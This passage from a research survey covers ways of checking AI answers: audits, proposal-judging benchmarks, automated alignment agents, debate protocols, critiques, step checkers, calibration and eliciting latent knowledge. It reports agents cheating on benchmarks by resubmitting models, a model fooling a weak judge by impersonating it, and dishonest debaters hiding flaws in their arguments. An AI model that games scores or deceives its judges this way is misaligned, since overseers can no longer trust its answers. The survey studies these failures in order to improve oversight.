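Instead, they took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to check each one with their own analysis or literature search, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had relied on. The scientists confirmed 79.4% of the statements overall, including 85.5% of those based on data analysis and 82.1% of those based on the literature, but only 57.9% of those that combined results into an interpretation. The percentages imply that there were only 19 statements of this last kind, of which 11 were confirmed,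 so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 80%.

A reader usually cares most about these interpretations, and an interpretation also depends on the statements beneath it. Suppose a conclusion needs three data analyses, two claims from the literature and one interpretation to be right, and errors are independent. It then holds with probability

0.855³ × 0.821² × 0.579 ≈ 0.24

Real errors may not be independent, and some conclusions are still true if one supporting claim is wrong. Even so, if only four out of five statements in a report are accurate, its main conclusion can easily be more likely wrong than right.

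The audit measured the reports' accuracy by treating the scientists' verdicts as correct, so it did not test how accurate the scientists were. A scientist who chose a different but equally reasonable analysis might have rejected a sound statement. Kosmos's developers also ran the audit themselves, on reports they considered representative.

*When AI Does Science* (2025) tested three of Kosmos's hypotheses in radiation biology by comparing them with baselines such as randomly chosen genes. If random genes predict an outcome about as well as the ones Kosmos picked, Kosmos has probably found only a general pattern in the data. One gene, CDO1, held up well, while a set of 12 genes had modest predictive power and missed the threshold for a discovery. Kosmos writes articulate explanations that connect data with the literature, so a reader would have had trouble predicting these results from the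 text alone.

Part of an audit is simple enough to automate. In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), people tried to trace 256 numerical claims from 18 submissions by AI research agents back to the agents' own files. Some numbers had no source. Others came from the wrong experiment, metric or run, which is probably harder to notice because the number does appear in the files. Software certified 85 claims as traceable, and human annotators agreed about 78 of them. Most of the claims that the software couldn't certify were traceable too, so a failed check was not good evidence of a mistake. Tracing a number also can't show whether the experiment behind it was any good.

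### Choosing between safety proposals

A research proposal has no results to check, so readers have to judge whether the work would be worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience to score 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner.

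Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time, when coin tosses would agree 50% of the time. Their judgement may have been better than this suggests. If one proposal is really better, and each researcher independently picks it with probability q, they agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

Agreement of 53% then corresponds to each researcher being right about 62% of the time. But researchers who share a mistaken assumption will agree more often than they are right.

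To get clearer cases, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They also capped how often any one proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. Other researchers' scores agreed with these labels an estimated 77% of the time. Because these cases were unusually clear, this figure doesn't measure how accurate experts are on proposals in general.

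The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time. This was only marginally better than chance, since guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%. No other model did clearly better than chance. One reason for the low accuracy was that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, which the researchers had been told not to focus on. Removing the question improved the models' accuracy by 17 percentage points, although only 18 pairs were suitable for this comparison.

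Fable 5 improved from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at maximum effort, still well below the researchers' 77%. It was the only model that improved with more reasoning both when comparing pairs of proposals and when scoring them one at a time.

It isn't clear how much this matters, because the labels in TASTE are researchers' preferences and nobody carried out the proposals. Si and colleagues found that experts' preferences were a poor guide to results, so even a model with a perfect score on TASTE might be bad at choosing proposals that work. A model that disagrees with the researchers might have better or worse judgement than they do, and the benchmark can't show which.

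### Replacing judgement with a score

The Anthropic agents that reduced ten measurable alignment failures could find out whether an idea worked, unlike the judges in TASTE. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built the agents on Claude Opus 4.8. The failures included deception and agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. Each agent proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a small model with it, received a score based on three to five benchmarks, and tried again. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours.

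For comparison, 28 safety researchers, who had each published on at least one of the ten failures, contributed 30 ideas covering seven of them. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the researchers closed 20%.

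The researchers had to submit their ideas without testing them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and probably included some luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the contest as a direct comparison.

But the inequality shows how much difference access to a score can make. Opus 4.8 did no better than chance on TASTE, so there is little reason to think it won by recognising good proposals in advance. It could try them and keep whatever worked, while the experienced researchers had to rely on their judgement. For three of the seven failures, none of the researchers' ideas scored above zero, though the scoring was strict. A method got zero if it failed to improve even one of the benchmarks or if it damaged the model's general abilities. Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas, and these did about as well as 30 runs in which the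 agents chose their own direction, so a good first idea may not help much if ideas are easy enough to test.

The benchmarks are still imperfect checks. In 2.4% of 1,601 attempts the agents cheated, usually by resubmitting the same model in the hope of scoring higher by chance. Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark for each failure from the agents to guard against methods that only exploited the benchmarks. The leading method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. When agents optimised for a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not carry over.

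This approach also requires someone to have noticed a failure and learned to measure it, so it can't help researchers choose between proposals about failures that nobody has seen yet. Many alignment proposals are about such failures.

### Time, knowledge and persuasion

Of the three reasons judges go wrong, the evidence comes closest to isolating attraction to what sounds right. Wen and colleagues gave judges the same time limits before and after the model was trained, and compared false acceptance rates on questions it got wrong both times. The judges put no less effort into checking the trained model's answers. In the reading task they used the full three minutes both times, and in the programming task they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The extra mistakes therefore almost certainly came from the answers themselves. Chandna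 and colleagues' criticism doesn't undermine this, because it concerns how the model came to write such answers.

In the reading task, the natural explanation is that the arguments persuaded the judges. The programming result is harder to interpret, because confusing code can hide a mistake without persuading anyone.

Lack of time must also have mattered. The passages in the reading task averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read, but the judges had only three minutes. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so the questions weren't beyond human ability. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit, so we don't know how many mistakes a longer one would have prevented.

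More time doesn't always help people judge answers. The researchers in TASTE spent about six minutes on each proposal, then discussed it for about four. Their agreement with researchers outside the discussion was 53% before it and 49% afterwards. Agreement rose only for judgements they felt strongly confident about, from 59% to 68%, and these were less than a fifth of all judgements.

Lack of knowledge can mean two different things. A judge may not know something that other experts know, in which case a better-informed judge would do better. In the recorded discussions for TASTE, one researcher's ignorance of earlier work explained only 9% of disagreements, fewer than the 17% that came from misreading a proposal. Different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations, explained 23%. Often nobody knows the answer to such a question until someone runs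 the experiment. (Another 21% came from researchers weighing novelty, importance and feasibility differently, which isn't necessarily a mistake.)

The reviewers in Si and colleagues' study were experts, but they also lacked knowledge that nobody had yet, because the ideas were only carried out between the two rounds of reviews. The AI ideas may have lost more points because their descriptions were more appealing, or because they had more of the flaws that only appear in practice. The study can't separate these explanations, but researchers could do so by having the same person rewrite all the proposals in the same style before anyone reviewed them. The physician with 1,000 treatments would gain little from such rewriting, since even a perfectly neutral description of each treatment wouldn't show her which one works.

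### Rejecting a correct answer

Competent readers can also reject a correct answer. In 1912 the meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. He had good evidence, including matching coastlines, rocks and fossils on opposite sides of the Atlantic, but most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s, when measurements of the sea floor convinced them.

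Their objections were often reasonable. Wegener suggested that the Earth's rotation and the tides moved the continents, and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys correctly calculated that these forces were far too weak. Readers had found a real mistake in Wegener's explanation, but they also rejected his true conclusion that the continents move. A pharmacologist could have made the same kind of mistake with GPT-4's drug pairs by rejecting the highest-scoring pair because its explanation made no biological sense.

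Wegener's case shows that experts sometimes reject important discoveries, but not how often they do. People remember him because he turned out to be right. Other theorists explained the matching coastlines by proposing that the whole Earth had expanded, and the geologists who correctly rejected that theory have been largely forgotten.

Measuring that rate would require collecting a sample of proposals before anyone knew which were right, then testing them all, including the ones experts disliked. Si and colleagues did something similar on a small scale by assigning ideas at random. For a theory like Wegener's, the follow-up would have taken half a century.

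## Debate, critique and breaking an answer into steps

The judges in those studies mostly read a finished answer and gave a verdict. They might do better if the answerer also had to respond to questions, defend the answer against an opponent or justify each step. Computer scientists have studied an extreme version of this, called an *interactive proof*, since the 1980s. In it, a checker with very limited ability questions a prover with unlimited ability and no reason to be honest.

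### Questioning an untrusted prover

A graph is a set of dots joined by lines. Two graphs are the same if relabelling the dots of one can give the other. That relabelling is a short certificate that they are the same, but nobody knows a form of short certificate that works for every pair of graphs that differ.

Suppose a prover claims that two large graphs differ. The checker secretly flips a coin to choose one of them, shuffles its labels at random, and asks the prover which graph it started from. If the graphs really differ, a sufficiently powerful prover can always tell, because the shuffled graph matches only one of them. If they are the same, the shuffled graph is equally likely to have come from either, so even an unlimited prover is right only half the time. A cheater therefore survives k rounds with probability

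(1/2)^k

After 20 rounds, the checker's false acceptance rate is about one in a million, which would give a precision ceiling of 99.9% at the physician's base rate of 0.1%. The checker only has to flip coins, shuffle labels and compare answers. The result gives it good reason to believe that the graphs differ, but doesn't show how they differ.

In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, proved that checkers of this kind can handle exactly the problems in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes everything in NP, as well as claims like "no selection from this list adds up to 150", for which nobody knows a short certificate. So a checker that can ask questions can sometimes verify claims that it could not verify by reading alone. But the prover may need an enormous amount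 of computing to answer, and the claim being checked has to be purely mathematical.

### Two models and a judge

A person questioning a language model usually doesn't know what to ask. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having a second model do the questioning. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Only one model can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

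For example, Alice might claim that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. The rules require her to split her count, so she says there are four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob disputes the second half. Alice says that two of those three are from 9 to 12, and Bob disputes that too. She then says that there is one prime from 9 to 10, and finally that it is 9. The judge only has to notice that 9 is 3 × 3. Each round halves the range, so a false count of the primes up to a billion would take about 30 rounds to expose, and the judge would still check only one number.

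The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues prove that if both models play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time can get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, while a judge who only reads one model's answer is limited to problems in NP. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the number of bits of the transcript the judge has to inspect can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the question's length.

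These theorems assume that the judge is never wrong about the final small claim and that the debaters can find any flaw that exists. The second assumption soon caused problems.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people about physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument whose fatal error was very hard to find, even for an opponent who knew the conclusion was false. They call this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*.

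Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Bob can run a quick test that shows it isn't prime. Alice argues that the number has no factor below some value X and none above it. Bob knows that one of these claims must be false, but he can't tell which without learning something about the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. Alice can then split whichever range he disputes in the same way.

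This trick would be easy to ban, but Barnes and Christiano also describe a general method. The dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that sounds reasonable and has about a 50% chance of being true even if her answer is false. She argues that the claim is true and that it implies her answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After enough rounds, she has probably relied on several false claims, but neither she nor her opponent knows which ones.

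If an argument has 1,000 steps and one hidden flaw, Bob has a 0.1% chance of finding the flaw by picking a step at random, so he has a needle-in-a-haystack problem of his own. The judge can hardly tell this dishonest argument from an honest one with no flaws, because almost every step she checks is correct.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can establish an argument only if the argument is short enough to search for flaws, or robust enough that a few flaws wouldn't make it wrong. They think many important decisions lack such arguments. An expert's confidence often comes from experience that she can't turn into steps a layperson could check.

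### Penalising fragile arguments

One solution, from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), is to make the debaters write out the full argument in steps that a person could judge. The honest side needs only a realistic amount of computing, and the judge makes a limited number of decisions. However, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written-out argument can be far too long to produce, even when the model's own reasoning is short.

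*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which Bob, the estimator, can doubt a claim by Alice, the prover, without finding the flaw in it. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob gives each one a probability. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether his probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim in the same way until a person judges the last one. Alice earns more the further off Bob's probability was, but only if she named the right direction.

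Suppose one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice can't do much better than pick a subclaim at random. It is probably true, so Bob's figure is off by only ten percentage points and she earns little. If Bob instead gives low probabilities to subclaims that Alice knows are true, she can pick one, say his probability is too low, and defend the subclaim until the judge agrees.

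For an honest Alice to win, she must be able to answer every question that her own breakdown raises, and her argument must be *stable*. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

for some small number ρ. An argument with 100 steps that all have to be right has ρ = 100, because 1% doubt about each step could add up to certainty that one of them is wrong. A conclusion that rests on many independent pieces of evidence can have a much lower ρ.

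Under these rules a fragile argument loses even if it is correct. Bob's side of the guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and the bound on his computation contains the factor 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about a billion when q is ten. An earlier version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly and had to be corrected.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Suppose the judge will accept a claim if most papers in a field support it, and Alice says that two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers really support it, so she has misdescribed at least one-sixth of all the papers, and these are among the two-thirds she cited. Bob picks one of her cited papers at random and has at least a

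(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

chance of catching a lie. If she says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single false one is enough to reverse the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. In that case he can object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses immediately.

When a paper's reliability is also in dispute, Alice has to break that down too, and Bob's chance of catching her in one debate shrinks to 1/ρ^d after d levels. With ρ = 4 and three levels, it is 1 in 64, so he needs 293 debates for a 99% chance. Checking every claim in a tree with 99 branches at each of three levels would take about 970,000 checks. Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on such problems if it uses no information from the human judge except her verdicts.

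Models may not learn to play these games as the theorems assume. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter model on prover-estimator debate about reading comprehension. The models settled into uninformative or exploitative strategies instead of honest ones. This is weak evidence against the protocol, because the debaters were tiny and the model that stood in for the human judge was much more capable than they were.

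### Written critiques

A critique is a shorter kind of debate. One model answers, another lists what it thinks is wrong, and the judge checks the list. Confirming a flaw, such as a security hole, is often far easier than finding it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises earlier studies in which critiques written by models helped people find mistakes in summaries and code. The critics also invented problems. Larger models were better critics, but their own answers were harder to criticise.

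Suppose a critic exposes a real flaw in 60% of the useless treatments and persuades the physician to reject 5% of the ones that work. This multiplies the odds that a remaining treatment works by 0.95/0.4, or about 2.4, raising her chance from 0.1% to 0.24%. To give her even odds, the critic would have to expose about 99.9% of the useless treatments. A critic that is very helpful to someone reviewing a single answer can therefore be almost useless in a large search, unless correct answers are fairly common.

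### Checking each step

Another approach is to check every step of an answer as the model writes it. Developers train models to do this checking, and *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) works out what such learned checkers can guarantee. The paper's checker reads the problem and the steps so far, then accepts or rejects the next step. If it rejects the step, the model writing the answer tries again.

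Checking each step can make an otherwise impractical search easy. If a proof has 50 steps, and only one of ten options works at each step, a guesser has practically no chance of writing the whole proof correctly. With a perfect step checker, it needs only about ten tries per step, or 500 in total. Balcan and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which a generator with only a small chance of getting each next step right becomes reliable.

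But the checker's mistakes accumulate. If it accepts 1% of wrong steps and every right one, about 8% of the steps it accepts are wrong, and the guesser gets all 50 steps right only 1.3% of the time. If it accepts 0.01% of wrong steps, the guesser gets all 50 right 96% of the time. Rejecting correct steps does much less damage, as with whole candidates. Balcan and colleagues therefore treat the two kinds of error separately and let the user set a limit on wrong acceptances. They prove how many wrong rejections are unavoidable under a given limit, and sometimes raising the limit by one avoids an arbitrarily large number of them.

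They also show why the checker should train on the kind of steps it will check in use. Its verdicts change what the generator writes next, so a checker trained only on old recorded steps can be given steps with mistakes that almost never appeared in its training data.

The theorems assume that someone can judge each step from the problem and the earlier steps alone. This assumption suits algebra better than a research plan, where the third step may be a mistake only because of what happens in the tenth. The basic checker also doesn't test for progress, so it can accept valid steps that lead nowhere.

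### Training models to be legible

Developers can also train a model to write answers that a weaker checker can follow. Kirchner and colleagues did this in 2024 with a game between a large model and a small one. The small model learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The large model was sometimes rewarded for correct solutions that the small model accepted, and sometimes for incorrect ones that it accepted. The deceptive solutions gave the small model practice at spotting errors, and the large model learned to write correct solutions that were easy to recognise.

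During training, somebody has to know which solutions are correct, but the hope is that the clear style will carry over to questions nobody has answered. Elasky and colleagues note that the method aims at legible reasoning, not at true conclusions. Legibility still helps when the answer is wrong, because the mistake is easier to find.

### Judges who lacked information

Most of the encouraging early experiments gave the debaters a text that the judge could not see. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories. Two models that had the story argued for different answers, and the judge saw only their arguments and any quotations that software had matched to the text. Both human and model judges did much better with debate than without it.

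Khan and colleagues also tried *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer, right or wrong, and the judge asks it questions. Human judges were right 78% of the time with consultancy and 88% with debate. When the researchers selected more persuasive arguments, judges became more accurate under debate and less accurate under consultancy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found a similar benefit when models trained by debating copies of themselves. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge in a consultancy, so these results matter for ordinary users.

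Much of the gain probably came from the quotations, because a debater who has read the story can show the judge the sentence that settles the question. A judge model that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, compared with 76% for the best debates. Nobody has such a text for an unsolved problem, so these results are weak evidence of how well debate would work in needle-in-a-haystack search.

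### Judges who lacked ability

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks. When the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, the judge did better with debate than when answering alone. When the judge had the same information but was a weaker model, as in the mathematics, science and logic tasks, debate had a small advantage or none.

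The 2026 results are better but uneven. Elasky and colleagues had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to programming problems and visual logic puzzles, with the full problem and answer visible to the judge. They scored the judges from 0 to 100 on how well they identified both right and wrong answers. Adding a critic raised the score by about 14 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models. For the other two, the changes were +1.4 and −0.2 points, which could easily be chance. In those two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Nearly all of the gain came from a single critique, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement.

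Where the critic helped, the judges' false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. That reduction is useful for training a model but far too small for finding a one-in-a-thousand answer.

The research group Arcadia Alignment ran the closest experiment to such a search. It drew 50 answers to each of 28 questions and had a weaker model judge them by giving each a score. On programming questions, choosing more strictly by the judge's score made the chosen answers less accurate, as Goodhart's law predicts. This decline disappeared when the judge also read a critique of each answer. Picking the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made no measurable difference. Adding a rebuttal from the answerer helped with programming and puzzles but hurt with proofs in Lean. With so few questions, the details could easily change.

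In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition mathematics, using the verdicts of a weaker judge model as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. Partway through training, about 90% of its answers contained remarks impersonating the judge or an opponent, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. When a critic trained alongside it, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there much longer. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%. The lasting accuracy is probably more valuable than the two extra points, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

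The critic needed a word limit. Without one, it won almost every debate by writing at length, which the judge found convincing. Asking the answerer for short numbered steps instead of adding a critic made the results worse. In another test, the researchers rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict. The critic improved slowly, while a model trained only to classify the same solutions became accurate, so recognising a wrong answer is evidently easier than convincing a weak judge that it is wrong.

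All these judges were models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with people as judges, 507 in total, on specialised topics such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The judges knew less than the debaters, but no text was hidden from them. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half the judges started with a false belief about the topic.

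| Judge | What the judge lacked | Without debate | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, Khan and colleagues | The story | 48% | 76% |
| People, Khan and colleagues | The story | 60% | 88% |
| People, Carro and colleagues | Expert knowledge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2, Carro and colleagues | Some ability | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Carro and colleagues | Some ability | 85.3% | 78.9% |

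Debate improved people's judgement, while consultancy had little effect. With debate, people were right 57.6% of the time, not far above the 50% they would get by guessing. Groups of people who took a weighted vote reached 65.3%. Debate sometimes helped model judges and sometimes hurt them, and larger panels didn't reliably help. In panels of copies of one model, outnumbered members gave up their answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

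Weaker judges may need a less combative format. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. The weakest judge did 6.3% better on average than with debate, while the two stronger judges did slightly worse.

### Parts that a judge can settle

All these methods replace a large question with smaller ones, so they work only if the answer breaks into parts that somebody can settle. A count of primes can be broken down until the last claim is about a single number. If a program is faulty, a critic can often name an input on which it fails, and anyone can run the program on that input to check.

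Debate alone can't settle whether most of the physician's treatments work. Two models could argue about a drug until they disagree only about whether enough of it reaches the lungs to block a certain protein. That question is much narrower than whether the drug works, but if nobody has measured the answer, neither the judge nor the debaters can settle it by talking. The debate can still save money by showing which measurement to make before anyone pays for a trial.

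Debate, critique and step-by-step checking can also lead a judge to reject a correct answer, because they test the argument that comes with the answer, and that argument can be bad. For example, GPT-4's explanation for its highest-scoring drug pair was wrong, so a competent critic would probably have persuaded a judge to reject the pair.

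## Accepting an answer on the model's record or confidence

If an answer can't be broken into parts that someone can check, the physician can still ask the model which of its 1,000 treatments is most likely to work. People rely on doctors and mechanics in much the same way. But the reply is useful only if the model has some information about which treatment works and the reply reflects that information. The physician needs evidence of both.

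### Calibration

A model is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the claims it gives an 80% chance are true. To measure this, researchers ask it many questions with known answers, group the answers by stated confidence, and compare each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the *expected calibration error*. Suppose a model gives 600 answers with 90% confidence, of which 510 (85%) are right, and 400 with 60% confidence, of which 240 (60%) are right. The gaps are five percentage points and zero, so the weighted average is three percentage points.

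A perfectly calibrated model can still be useless for a search. If it gives each of the 1,000 treatments a 0.1% chance, its probabilities match the facts exactly, but they don't help the physician find the cure. She needs a model with *resolution*, meaning that it gives right candidates higher probabilities than wrong ones. Adjusting a model's confidence usually doesn't provide this. Reddy M and Karmakar point out that the choice of the highest-scoring candidate depends only on the order of the scores. A correction that keeps the order therefore doesn't change which candidate is chosen.

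A model can also be well calibrated on average but very badly calibrated on the questions that matter. Suppose it is 90% confident in each of a large set of answers, 95% of them to routine questions and 5% to research questions. If it is right on 94% of the routine questions and 14% of the research questions, it is right on 90% overall and looks perfectly calibrated.

### Coverage without identifiability

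Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that a model able to produce the right answer may be unable to recognise it. Suppose exactly one of 100 options is bad, and a generator picks every option equally often no matter which one is bad. A single sample is then good 99% of the time, but a judge with no other information can't tell which option is bad, however many samples it gets.

To see why, suppose the judge compares options 3 and 7. A useful judge has to prefer 7 more than half the time if 3 is the bad one, and 3 more than half the time if 7 is. The samples follow the same distribution in both cases, so the judge behaves the same way in both and can't meet both requirements.

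Good answers are abundant in this example, but the argument also holds when only one option is good. If a model lists each treatment equally often no matter which one works, more lists won't help the physician or the model identify the one that does. That information has to come from elsewhere, such as a test or something the model learned in training.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues also show that being able to check a finished answer may not help in judging a first step. For example, a puzzle might be solved if either x is true or the remaining variables satisfy a long formula. Anyone can quickly check a complete solution, but setting x to false is a good first move only if the formula has a solution, and finding that out can be as hard as any problem in NP.

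Model judges still do well in some fields. On the harder MATH problems, selection by model judges raised accuracy from 48.8% to 71.2%, with coverage at 75.0%. A model can check a calculation by redoing it, but it can't rerun a clinical trial. In other tests, selection by a judge with misleading preferences gave worse results than no selection.

Using a second model as the judge doesn't necessarily solve this. mochenyang (2026), in *LLM's Verification Problem*, calls that design circular when checking is about as hard as solving. In translation, for example, the checker more or less has to translate the text again. The criticism is slightly too pessimistic, because a second attempt does provide evidence if its errors are independent of the first attempt's. But language models' errors often overlap, so the second attempt may add little evidence.

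### Recognising facts before producing them

For plain facts, recognising an answer does seem easier than producing one. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight small open models invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained each model on ten paraphrases of each fact, and tested after every round whether it could name the cure and whether it could judge a proposed cure. The models learned to judge before they learned to name. When training continued on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to name the cure faster than the ability to judge one. This makes sense, since judging takes only a yes or no, while naming takes the whole answer.

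A model's recognition of correct answers can be unreliable when facts change. After Davidson and colleagues replaced the answers in the training sentences, the models produced the new answers but accepted both new and old as correct.

The same advantage appeared with real facts. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right about half the time. When asked to judge a proposed score, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of wrong ones. It is therefore fairly good at settling a disagreement between two friends who remember different scores, if one of them is right. Assuming its errors on the two scores are independent, it accepts only the correct score 70% of the time, only the wrong one 2.4% of the time, and both or neither the rest of the time.

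But these error rates are far too high for a needle search. A judge that accepts 80% of right candidates and 12% of wrong ones multiplies the odds by 6.7, which would raise the physician's chance from 0.1% to about 0.7%. Asking the models to reason for longer didn't help overall, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both right and wrong statements. The small model GPT-5.4 Nano declined most requests to produce the more obscure facts but still judged statements about them.

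The advantage also depends on how much has been written about a fact. Few people write about winning lottery numbers after the draw, and models often could neither produce nor recognise them. No one has written that an undiscovered treatment works, so a model would have to infer it from other knowledge. Davidson and colleagues deliberately left such inferences out of their experiments.

### How often models guess

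A model that can't answer a question correctly can refuse to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models do this, using factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version of the test, defines the *hallucination rate* as the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't correct, which also include partial answers and refusals. A model that never refuses and never gives a partial answer has a rate of 100%, even if most of its answers are correct.

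The rate varies widely among leading models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported in September a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A user mostly wants to know how often the answers she gets are right. If a model answers a share c of all questions correctly and has hallucination rate h, that figure is

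c / (c + h(1 − c))

The table applies this formula to five models. The 2025 accuracy and hallucination figures come from *AA-Omniscience* (2025) and, for Gemini 3 Pro, from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. For the two 2026 models, one input is calculated from the net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones).

| Model | Correct, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Correct, of answers given |
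|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (2026) | 59% | 11% | 93% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 68% | 69% | 76% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 53% | 88% | 56% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39% | 81% | 44% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 26% | 42% |

Progress since 2025 is probably larger than it looks, because the newer version of the test dropped questions that had become too easy. Fable 5.1 can answer the most questions correctly, but Gemini 4 Carbon's answers are safer to accept because it declines many of the questions it would get wrong. Claude 4.5 Haiku guessed much less than GPT-5, but about the same share of its answers were wrong because it could answer so few questions correctly.

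All these questions have recorded answers. A low hallucination rate is therefore good evidence that a model can tell which recorded facts it has learned, but much weaker evidence that it can tell a true new hypothesis from a false one. On the physician's question, the model that hallucinates least might say that it doesn't know. That honest answer would stop her from acting on a guess, but she would still have 1,000 treatments to test.

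### Eliciting latent knowledge

A model may also have the relevant knowledge but fail to report it. Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). In their example, an AI system operates a vault containing a diamond and predicts what the vault's camera will show. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The system's internal state may represent the theft, but a person watching the video would believe the diamond is safe.

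The developers want a *reporter*, a part of the system that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases that people have labelled. Unfortunately, two very different reporters would do equally well:

- One translates the system's internal state into an honest answer.
- The other predicts what a person who saw the video would believe.

The honest reporter and the one that predicts people's beliefs differ only where people are fooled, and the developers have no correct labels for those cases. Mistaken labels favour the reporter that predicts beliefs. If the camera fooled people in 100 of 10,000 training cases, the honest reporter disagrees with 100 labels, while the other can match all 10,000. Removing doubtful cases takes away this advantage but doesn't give the honest reporter one.

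A model trained on doctors' ratings of treatments could similarly learn to recommend whatever doctors would find convincing, which the physician could already have found out by asking her colleagues.

### Consistency and easy questions

One idea is to look for the truth by its logical structure, without any labels. A statement and its negation can't both be true. In 2022 Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to assign probabilities to a statement x and its negation ¬x. They minimised

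[p(x) − (1 − p(¬x))]² + min(p(x), p(¬x))²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises assigning 50% to each. Averaged across several models and data sets, the probe was about four percentage points more accurate than asking the model directly.

Many things other than truth satisfy these conditions. Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that a probe can fit them with any yes-or-no property that flips between the two statements. When they added a random word to the end of each question, the probe could learn to detect the word. When the text included the opinion of a character called Alice, it could learn her opinion. The original problem therefore remains, because a probe could also learn what a labeller would believe, which is usually consistent too.

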